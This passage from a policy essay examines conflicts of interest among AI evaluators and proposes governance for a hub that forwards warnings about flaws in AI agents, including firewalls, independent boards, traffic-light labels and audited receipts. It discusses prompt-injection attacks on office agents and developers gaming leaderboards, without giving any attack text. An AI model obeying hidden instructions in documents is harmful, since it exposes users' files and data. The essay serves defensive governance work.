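### When a competitor buys a stake

Scale AI supplied many of the leading developers with labelled training data and also tested and ranked models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company, and that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back.

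OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, but it had reportedly started doing so months before the deal, so its departure is poor evidence of a reaction to Meta. Google's departure is better evidence. A customer's orders for training data can show what it wants its next model to do, and Google evidently didn't want to rely on Scale's assurances that it would protect such information. As with the investors who backed rival startups, a competitor's partial ownership was enough to worry customers.

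Google could go to other data suppliers, but a developer might find it harder to leave a dominant evaluator, especially if customers or regulators expected to see that evaluator's results.

Hugging Face may soon raise the same problem. In October 2026 Anthropic was in early discussions with it about evaluating Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Hugging Face could meet that condition and still belong to Nvidia, which has its own models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the evaluators it now uses, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone through, any other developer that used Goodfire would have had to decide whether to let an OpenAI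 subsidiary examine its models.

A business tie doesn't always lead to flattering results. Gray Swan, a startup that ranks models on safety, developed 12 tests with Nvidia. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan still found one of Nvidia's models the most vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material a model reads, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks. The best model, from Google, had a 2.3% chance. Gray Swan says it pays for its public rankings itself and keeps editorial control. Nvidia's bad score is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't tell whether different attacks would have made Nvidia look even worse.

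### Rankings that depend on the firms they rank

An evaluator may also depend on developers that don't own it. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking, but they need developers to supply the models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had privately tested several versions of a model and could then choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

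Choosing the best of many scores can raise a model's ranking even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, a boost that a small developer submitting one model doesn't get.

The study also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers could train on this data to do better in the Arena. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%.

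The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test as many versions as it liked, and that they published scores only for released models. They also objected that the 112% figure came from an automated benchmark, not Arena votes.

The last objection is fair, because the 112% is not a gain in the ranking itself. The first is less convincing, because a rule that is open to everyone can still favour companies that can afford to build 27 versions. The second didn't hold in at least one important case. In April 2025 the Arena listed a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the one Meta had released. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their own policy. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticised, so they also had an interest in the result.

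OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI presented in November 2024. Epoch did not disclose the funding until around December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on this material, and admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

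It is reassuring that Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, which was awkward for OpenAI, its funder. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the earlier one, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. But access to the problems gave OpenAI an advantage over other developers. Even without training on them, it could study which kinds its models failed and work on those skills.

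### Evaluators inside the developers

In his September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a great idea and promised to do the same, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Within a week, Anthropic named its first such evaluator: Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access.

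OpenAI then signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered them versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment.

An evaluator working inside an AI company can see much more than outsiders normally can. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, outside teams have tested early versions of its models before release. Such a team learns only what its own tests reveal, while an evaluator inside the company may also discover problems that the developer knows about but hasn't disclosed.

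An embedded evaluator with access to A's flaw reports might notice that A had found a weakness in B's agent and kept quiet. In the forwarding model, this access raises the chance that A's silence is discovered, provided the evaluator is free to tell someone. But OpenAI's four assessments concern its own models and safeguards, so they wouldn't normally cover how it handles flaws in competitors' systems.

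The assessors also have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

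OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Responding to such criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

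A developer can also refuse to give an evaluator access. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, although it had usually given the institute access voluntarily.

### Who decides what evaluators may tell others

The developers fear that an evaluator will pass their secrets to a rival. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express, that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. The terms now vary by evaluator.

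| Evaluator | Who controls its report |
|---|---|
| Those Anthropic has worked with before | The evaluator chooses its methods and conclusions and what to publish, according to Anthropic |
| Those new to Anthropic | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports at first |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Apollo writes two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |

Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from asking Apollo to cut material merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge that conclusion.

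Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report when the records don't settle the matter. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised.

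An evaluator may also hold back even if no contract requires it to, because developers choose who gets access and it may want to be invited back. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed except through OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. But they also acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

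These terms mostly concern what evaluators may publish, and the published descriptions mention no right to warn another developer privately. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could recognise when a problem at one probably exists at the other. But under the kind of confidentiality clause Reuters saw, an evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish confidential information, and would presumably need it to warn a competitor privately too. If METR found a problem at OpenAI, OpenAI would then decide whether Anthropic heard about it, even though METR sells no models and has no reason to keep the problem quiet.

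The developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but an evaluator who saw a problem at OpenAI could not also be working at Anthropic to recognise it there.

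## Separating the hub from the competitor

Developer A has a conflict of interest because it decides what happens to the warning about B's agent and also gains when B loses customers. A could separate these roles by walling off the hub's staff from its product business, moving the hub into a separate company, giving up control of the hub's money and staff, or handing the work to a public body. Each step makes it harder for A to interfere, but also tends to move the hub further from the engineers who know most about office agents.

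| Design | Withholding | Slanted or selective reports | Misuse of members' reports | Members stop reporting | Cost in skill and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal and a firewall inside A | Somewhat less likely | Somewhat less likely | Much less likely if A enforces the rules | Little change, since B can't see inside A | Low, unless the best experts must stand aside |
| Separate company with an independent board | Less likely if A can't replace the board | Less likely | Much less likely | Some improvement | Moderate |
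| Money and staff that no member controls | A's motive disappears, but large payers may get gentler treatment | Large payers may still benefit | Mostly removed | Clear improvement | High, because the body must hire its own experts |
| Public body | No commercial motive, but political ones remain | Political pressure remains | Mostly removed | Depends on whether the body also punishes firms | High where public pay is low or leaders change often |

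### Recusal and firewalls inside the firm

Recusal means that people with a stake in a decision take no part in it, so the engineers who build A's agent would not handle reports about B's. A firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that keep hub information from A's commercial staff. Google's Project Zero keeps its unpublished reports behind such a firewall.

A firewall has to restrain managers more than engineers. In the first example of the forwarding model, A is $2.5 million better off on average if it keeps quiet. An engineer who owns one ten-thousandth of A would gain $250, and few people would risk their reputation for so little. But her manager can offer her a promotion or threaten her job. A could protect her by fixing the hub's budget in advance and letting someone outside the product business decide her pay. A's chief executive is still in charge of both the hub and the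 product business, though, and can hardly recuse themselves from running the company.

These rules work best against misuse of members' reports, because A can record who opened a file and punish anyone who had no reason to. They work less well against withholding, which doesn't require any information to pass between the hub and the rest of A. The head of the hub already knows that A sells an office agent and can delay a report about B without speaking to anyone. A can also delay every warning without breaking a rule, by giving the hub only two testers for two hundred reports.

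An engineer who has spent a year at the hub reading about B's weaknesses will still remember them when she moves to A's product team. A could make her wait six months before moving, but that would make the hub a less attractive place to work.

A's best specialists in hidden instructions probably work on A's own agent. If they recuse themselves, the hub loses much of the expertise that was the reason for letting A run it. Recusal does little harm if A has plenty of other qualified people.

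### A separate company

A could instead move the hub into a subsidiary with its own staff, records and board. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires something similar of data intermediaries, which are businesses that help other organisations share data. An intermediary must provide the service through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own purposes. It may use information about activity on the service, such as who connected and when, only to develop the service. It also can't base its prices on whether customers buy its other products.

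Under these duties, A's subsidiary couldn't train A's agent on B's reports or give a discount to members who bought that agent. The duties do less to prevent withholding, because a subsidiary that leaves a warning unread for three weeks hasn't used it. They also might not apply to an AI hub with a fixed list of members, since the Act excludes services that only a closed group uses.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the regime as part of a wider simplification of digital rules. Registration would be voluntary, and intermediaries could keep the service functionally separate without setting up another company. That would bring the European model closer to a firewall inside the firm.

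The board's independence matters more than legal separation, which achieves little if the competitor owns the subsidiary and appoints everyone on its board. Maersk put its share of TradeLens into a separate division but still owned that division.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, offers one model. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Even if the industry governors all vote together, they need two public governors for a majority. A public governor may have no material business relationship with an industry member. SAFE's announced principles don't settle how board seats would be divided between public and industry governors, or whether public governors could have such relationships.

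Thomas, who proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, would have member firms elect the industry governors, so A would have no automatic seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This would stop A from filling the board with its friends, but it would also let the developers as a group reject anyone who worried all of them. Competitors can share an interest at their customers' expense, as the stock exchanges did with their price feed.

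Even a good board can't read every report. It can set a deadline for forwarding reports and dismiss a director who ignores it, but the staff decide what to do with a researcher's warning on the day it arrives.

### Money and staff that members don't control

A hub with its own income and employees comes closer to what Provan and Kenis call a separate administrator. Its independence depends more on whether its funders can withdraw their money than on who they are. If six developers each voluntarily give the hub 5 million dollars a year, any one of them can put a sixth of the budget at risk by threatening to leave. A compulsory charge removes that threat even if the same six firms pay it.

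Thomas suggests a charge on companies that supply computing power, who would pass the charge on to their customers. This would reduce any single developer's influence over the budget. The law would set a minimum and a maximum charge, so that the body neither ran short of money nor grew without limit. Some companies would still be both payers and members, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing power and develop AI models, but none of them could cut off the money alone.

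He also wants full-time staff who answer to the board, with employees borrowed from member companies to help write technical rules. Borrowing people makes sense for rule-writing, where others can challenge their proposals. Letting them handle reports is riskier, because an engineer on loan from A would soon return to A with what she had learned about B.

The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which each factory was randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of the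 measurements.

Auditors under the new system were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass. The researchers chose the factories at random, so the more honest reporting can't be due to cleaner factories having volunteered.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from repeated measurements. In the forwarding model, central payment reduces what an auditor gains by pleasing the client, while repeated measurements raise the chance that someone discovers a false report.

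An AI evaluator whose client chooses it, pays it and may hire it again is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. A central fund could pay it instead, and another team could rerun some of its tests. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and some already work for several rivals. The result also applies less directly to a hub's operator, because nobody can recheck a warning that A never mentioned, whereas a second inspector can measure a factory's smoke again.

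American rules on AI audits are only starting to address these questions. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Connecticut has focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

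A requirement for an independent audit might only bar the auditor from owning shares in the developer, or it might also stop the developer from choosing, paying or dismissing the auditor. A ban on shareholding would not have solved Gujarat's problem, which came from how factories hired their auditors. If Illinois applied FINRA's stricter test for public governors to auditors, the test would probably rule out anyone the developer paid.

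The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 lets them choose their own auditors. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord calls for each company to work with an independent external auditor, but doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors may be excellent, but the companies will have hired them much as Gujarat's factories hired theirs before the experiment.

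### Why pilots reported to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Airlines had no reliable way to pass such warnings to each other, so this could happen even if United had no wish to harm a competitor.

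In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme to collect reports of near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers distrusted it because the FAA also enforced the rules they might have broken. The FAA promised some protection from punishment, but they had to trust the agency that could punish them to keep that promise.

People were afraid to send safety reports to the FAA, so it arranged for NASA to receive and analyse them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work under NASA in 1976. The crucial change was that the FAA no longer saw reports with people's names on them. NASA earned reporters' trust even though the FAA continued to fund the system.

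The system separates the reporter's identity from their account of what happened. On the traditional paper form, a strip holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the strip as dated proof of filing and remove names and other identifying details before the account goes into a public database. Reports of accidents and crimes don't get this protection. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can act on it, but NASA can't order a repair.

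Reports have grown from a few hundred a month in the early years to several thousand a month now. Trust explains only part of this growth. Electronic filing is easier, and prompt filing can spare a pilot a penalty, as Accascina found. But the FAA had already offered protection in 1975, and that didn't overcome pilots' distrust. They seem to have wanted both a promise of leniency and someone other than the regulator to read their reports.

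NASA also ran no airline, so it had no commercial motive to withhold a warning, slant it or copy an idea from it.

A hub can hide who reported a problem, but it often can't hide whose product has it. AI developers would be much harder to disguise than pilots. A report about "a pilot on approach to Dulles" could come from thousands of people, while a report about an office agent from a leading developer might have six possible sources, and one detail about the product could narrow them to B. Pilots can also learn that a mountain is a hazard without knowing who nearly hit it, but C, which built a product on B's model, needs to know that the flaw is in B's model.

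The reporters also fear different things. The government could promise a pilot some protection from punishment because it controlled the punishment. B fears losing its customers, and no agency can promise they will stay. Even if Congress limited lawsuits over reports, a bank could still switch to A.

The mountain near Dulles threatened every airline that flew past it, so TWA's rivals had nothing to gain from keeping it dangerous. NASA's success is therefore good evidence that a trusted outsider can get people to share warnings about dangers they all face. It is much weaker evidence that rival firms would tell an outsider about flaws in their own products. An attacker can also adapt, unlike a confusing approach procedure, and one who learns the hidden sentence can use it again the same afternoon. Carefully removing identities could take more time than B has.

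### Public bodies as operators

In the United States, the obvious public candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It sells no models, so it wouldn't profit if B's customers moved to A. But it has had trouble keeping a leader. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

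Excluding people with industry ties reduces one conflict of interest, but many people who understand advanced models learned about them while working at a developer. A public hub that hired none of them would struggle to tell serious reports from mistaken ones.

Limits on government pay make the problem worse. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year and says Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. He accepts that Congress could, in theory, give a public regulator the same money and freedom as a private one. Industry insiders also doubt that CAISI has enough technical expertise and funding, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The pay gap is real, but the insiders' doubts warrant some caution because parts of the industry want to set up their own body.

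A public body also has political interests. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so officials might hesitate to circulate bad news about a developer with allies in the White House. His plan would also require foreign firms to follow rules they could not vote on, and a hub designed similarly might not treat warning those firms as urgent.

He would also make part of CAISI the core of the regulator that supervises AI developers. If the same office collected voluntary reports, it would have the same problem the FAA had in 1975, and developers would hesitate to tell it about a near miss. The lesson from aviation is to keep a public hub separate from the agency that can punish its members.

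### When a neutral body does worse

An independent hub may cause more harm than it prevents if it is slow. Suppose the chance of harm rises by one percentage point for each day B isn't told of its flaw, up to 20% if B is never told. A's experienced engineers need two days to check a report, while a neutral body needs ten. The neutral body always forwards the warning, so the chance of harm is 10%. With A, the chance is 2% if it forwards the warning and 20% if it doesn't. B is therefore better off with the neutral body only if A would withhold more than about 44% of warnings.

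If the neutral body cuts its checking time to four days, B is better off with it whenever A withholds more than about 11%. Making a neutral body faster can therefore matter as much as proving its independence.

Twenty engineers at the salary Thomas mentions would cost $20 million a year. Six large developers could pay about $3.3 million each. If 120 members shared the cost equally, each would owe about $167,000, which is a lot for a small business that only wants to know whether its office agent is safe. Charging members by size would help, but it would also make the hub depend more on the largest developers.

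A neutral body may also lack access. It can test a product that is on sale, but it can't see B's internal records or an unreleased model unless B agrees. A competing operator has the same problem, and B is even less likely to open its records to A. The neutral body therefore has less access than a regulator with legal powers, but probably no less than A would.

The hub's lack of skill matters less for a flaw in one member's product than for an attack that affects every member. B's own engineers are the best people to check a report about B's agent, so the hub could send them the hidden sentence at once, marked as unconfirmed. B would receive more false alarms, but it wouldn't have to wait ten days for someone else to finish testing. The hub does need its own experts to work out whether A's and C's agents have the same weakness.

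### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would fall between a separate company and an independently funded one. The plan grew out of a proposal Demis Hassabis published in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testing could later become compulsory for any model on sale in the United States. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* says the three companies were discussing such a body before Dario Amodei's September essay called for coordination.

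Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government involved. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays a report that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

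According to the fullest account of the plan, from late September, the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would have four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, explain how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group was still debating whether the body should test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they doubted that CAISI had enough resources.

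Whether the Authority becomes a hub depends on that debate and on who receives the incident reports. If it only writes reporting rules, it has no warnings to withhold, but the conflict of interest then affects how it writes the rules. For example, it could define "affected organisation" so narrowly that C never hears about B's model. If it also collects reports or test results, every concern about an operator applies to it directly.

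Its founders take FINRA as their model, but the resemblance is partial.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for the firms it regulates | Not settled |
| Funding | The industry | Probably mostly the industry |
| Government supervisor | The SEC, which can change its rules | None |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Not announced |
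| Enforcement | Binding rules, with fines | Not set out |

Thomas names three key features of a body like FINRA: compulsory membership, industry funding, and an agency that can direct or veto the body's actions. The Authority has a plan for industry funding but no supervising agency. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

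Even with all three features, FINRA has critics who think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply fully. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. Kahn, who reports both criticisms, notes that SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may benefit when brokers look bad. Still, the main temptation for an industry-funded AI body would be similar leniency toward its largest payers.

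Thomas expects rivalry to counteract this, because every rule burdens some developers more than others and so somebody will always want it enforced. That seems right for a rule that hurts only B, but it is less reassuring when all three founders would prefer a weak rule.

The founders could also influence which competitors have to undergo testing. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, according to 李, but the Authority would set the thresholds that might bring them in later. Thomas wants the government supervisor to control such thresholds because established firms have an interest in where they are set, but the Authority has no supervisor.

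SiliconANGLE reported that Hassabis proposed a board of independent technical experts and open-source representatives, with private companies supplying most of the computing equipment and technical talent. The board would help protect outsiders, provided its members could get independent advice. If the engineers and machines all came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the board might have little information beyond what those companies' staff told it.

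The names under discussion show how hard it is to find experts without ties. Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluator METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. METR works for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Authority would certify auditors, so she might have to step aside whenever it considered METR or a competitor. Another candidate, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject extremely well. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and some may not have been interested.

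Firms outside the founding group object for different reasons. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Reserving seats and votes for smaller developers would address much of his objection. It wouldn't satisfy Zuckerberg, who rejects industry-wide coordination and, ETV Bharat reports, thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. His approach would avoid a cartel, but B would learn of a flaw in its agent from others only if someone happened to tell it.

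Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio criticised the voluntary start in Hassabis's plan. Bengio understood the practical case for it, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies follow the rules and a clear plan for making them compulsory. But in December David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's latest plan for legal requirements "regulatory capture", since large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would burden makers of small custom models. In July Sacks had been more favourable to the FINRA idea, which he preferred to direct government regulation.

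At the start of December, the Authority's planned launch was at most a few months away, but Congress had passed no law to give it a supervisor or make its rules binding. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement. Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are due to hire their external auditors by 31 December, which may be before the body meant to certify auditors exists.

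## Rules that limit what the operator can hold back

A may run its hub for years before anyone replaces it, but until then the members can reduce the number of decisions it makes. For example, if they agree in advance whom A must tell, A's interest in B's customers can't affect that choice. However, A usually keeps some other choice that can do similar damage, and some rules may discourage people from reporting at all.

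### Forwarding without a decision

Under automatic forwarding, the researcher picks B's product from a list on the hub's form, and the software sends her whole report to B the moment it reaches A. A's staff can still test the attack and send B their findings later.

This speed brings B more false alarms. If 200 reports arrive in a year and each takes an engineer two hours, B spends 400 hours on them, less than a quarter of one person's working year. That is worthwhile for a large developer. But anyone can now use AI to write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, and 20,000 such reports would keep more than 20 engineers busy for a year. Somebody would have to filter them, which would give A back some of its discretion. A filter does less harm if A can rank reports but not block them.

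The software also needs data on who is affected. The researcher may not know that C built its product on B's model, in which case she won't name C on the form. The hub could keep a register of which members use whose models and copy C in automatically, though B may not want A to hold a list of its customers.

Forwarding a report achieves little if B ignores it, which is why Google's Project Zero combines private notice with a publication deadline. A hub that copied this should count the deadline from when the report arrives. If it counts only from when A finishes checking the report, A can delay publication by checking slowly.

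A deadline suits ordinary software better than AI models because a software repair usually removes the flaw. B may only be able to make its agent less likely to obey hidden instructions, and a reworded instruction could work again next week. Publishing the original instruction after 90 days might then hurt B's customers even if B had done all it could. The hub could instead publish the product's name, the severity rating and the dates it received and forwarded the report. Outsiders would see that A took 40 days to forward it, and attackers would learn very little.

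### Telling every member at once

A simultaneous-release rule prevents A from warning its best customers a week before everyone else. The rule also has to cover A's own product engineers, who should receive the warning at the same time as B's. Otherwise A can fix its own agent first and still truthfully say that it told all the other members at once.

This rule works well for an attacker's method that threatens everyone, but for a flaw in B's agent, it spreads a working attack among people who don't need it. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the hidden sentence before B repairs the flaw. The chance of at least one leak is about 3% with six recipients and about 45% with 120.

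A hub could therefore tell B first about a flaw in B's product, then tell the other members all at once when B has a fix or after two weeks, whichever comes first. But A would then decide whether a report describes a common threat or a flaw in one product, and it could call B's flaw a common threat to embarrass B. The members could instead let the researcher or an outside tester decide.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information into categories, each with fixed recipients. Evaluation results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to government, other developers and independent experts. Details of current and planned training runs would go only to government. This would reduce an operator's discretion, but the categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a new way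 to make a model obey its instructions is a safeguard, but it also shows how advanced the developer's methods are.

The same proposal would let developers receive information from others only if they contribute some themselves. This discourages firms from taking without giving, but it is a bad rule for warnings about the recipient's own product. If B had never contributed, its customers would keep losing files because of B's choice. A hub could keep this rule for general lessons and still forward urgent warnings to everyone affected, including firms that aren't members.

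### Removing names

Some people will report only if they can stay anonymous. An engineer at C might worry about her job if she criticises A, which supplies C with computing power. An independent researcher might worry that a developer will close her account. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting channels they compared accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Researchers also told them that the channels' rules on anonymity were unclear.

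Researchers who send reports, like pilots, are fairly easy to keep anonymous, but the developer a report concerns is much harder to hide. If each yes-or-no detail in a report rules out half of the remaining candidates, about 13 details are enough to single out one pilot among 10,000, but two or three are enough to single out one of six AI developers.

A hub could remove details until at least three developers fit the description. The published report might then read "an AI agent followed an instruction hidden in a document", which would protect B, but C's engineers would learn almost nothing new from it. Removing the reporter's name is still worthwhile, because B rarely needs it to fix the flaw.

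Anonymity gives A another respectable reason to remove useful detail. To limit this, the researcher could mark the parts of her report that might identify her, and A would have to forward the rest unchanged.

### Traffic light labels

Security teams often mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The source chooses the label, which sets how far recipients may share the information.

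| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If B receives the hidden sentence under TLP:AMBER, it can tell a bank that uses its agent which feature to switch off, but under TLP:AMBER+STRICT it can't. The labels are simple enough to use during an attack, and they make it harder for A to withhold a report over vague worries about confidentiality. For example, if the researcher chose TLP:GREEN, A can't claim that she wanted secrecy.

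The labels limit sharing but never require it. A can receive a TLP:CLEAR report, tell nobody and still comply with the protocol. A cautious researcher can make things worse by choosing TLP:RED, because A then needs her permission to forward anything to B. A hub needs a second label that names who must receive the report, and its form should explain that the developer of the affected product is always included. The protocol isn't a contract, so a member that ignores a label faces a penalty only if the hub's own agreement provides for one.

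### Receipts and an outside auditor

Forwarding rules are of little use if nobody can tell when A breaks them. A system of receipts could work like this:

1. The researcher submits her report on 3 March. The hub's software computes a fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. It sends her a receipt with the fingerprint, the time and a number, say 4127.
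2. The software sends a copy of the receipt to an auditor whom A doesn't employ. The copy leaves out the hidden sentence, so it would be of little use to a thief.
3. When A forwards the report, B's software computes the fingerprint of what arrived and sends it to the auditor with the time.
4. Each week the auditor compares the two lists. If receipt 4127 has no partner, A hasn't forwarded the report. If the partner has a different fingerprint, A changed the text.
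5. The auditor asks A to explain each gap. If A can't do so within two days, the researcher gives the auditor her own copy, the auditor checks it against the fingerprint, and B gets the original.

The researcher can remain anonymous throughout, because she can use the receipt number to ask what happened to her report.

Comparing the lists is cheap, but judging A's explanations isn't. A may claim that it tested the attack and found that it didn't work, and the auditor may have time to retest only some of the reports that A dismissed. In the first example of the forwarding model, A withheld the warning because the chance of discovery was only 10%, and it would have forwarded the warning above 22.5%. Suppose the auditor retests a random share *a* of the dismissed reports and always recognises a real flaw. The chance of discovery becomes

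q = 0.1 + 0.9a

Retesting one report in seven raises q to about 0.229, which is just enough. If the auditor retests one in five, q is 0.28. Silence then costs A $11.6 million on average but brings in $10.5 million, so A forwards the warning.

Fingerprints also help against the vague note. A did well by sending B a note without the hidden sentence because there was only a 2% chance that anyone could show A had held something back. With the other numbers unchanged, A no longer gains by sending the note once that chance reaches 20%.

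These results assume that A loses $100 million if its silence is exposed. If the auditor reports only to A's managers and exposure costs A just $40 million, the tipping point rises to about 56%, and the auditor would have to retest more than half of the dismissed reports. The members should therefore see the auditor's findings.

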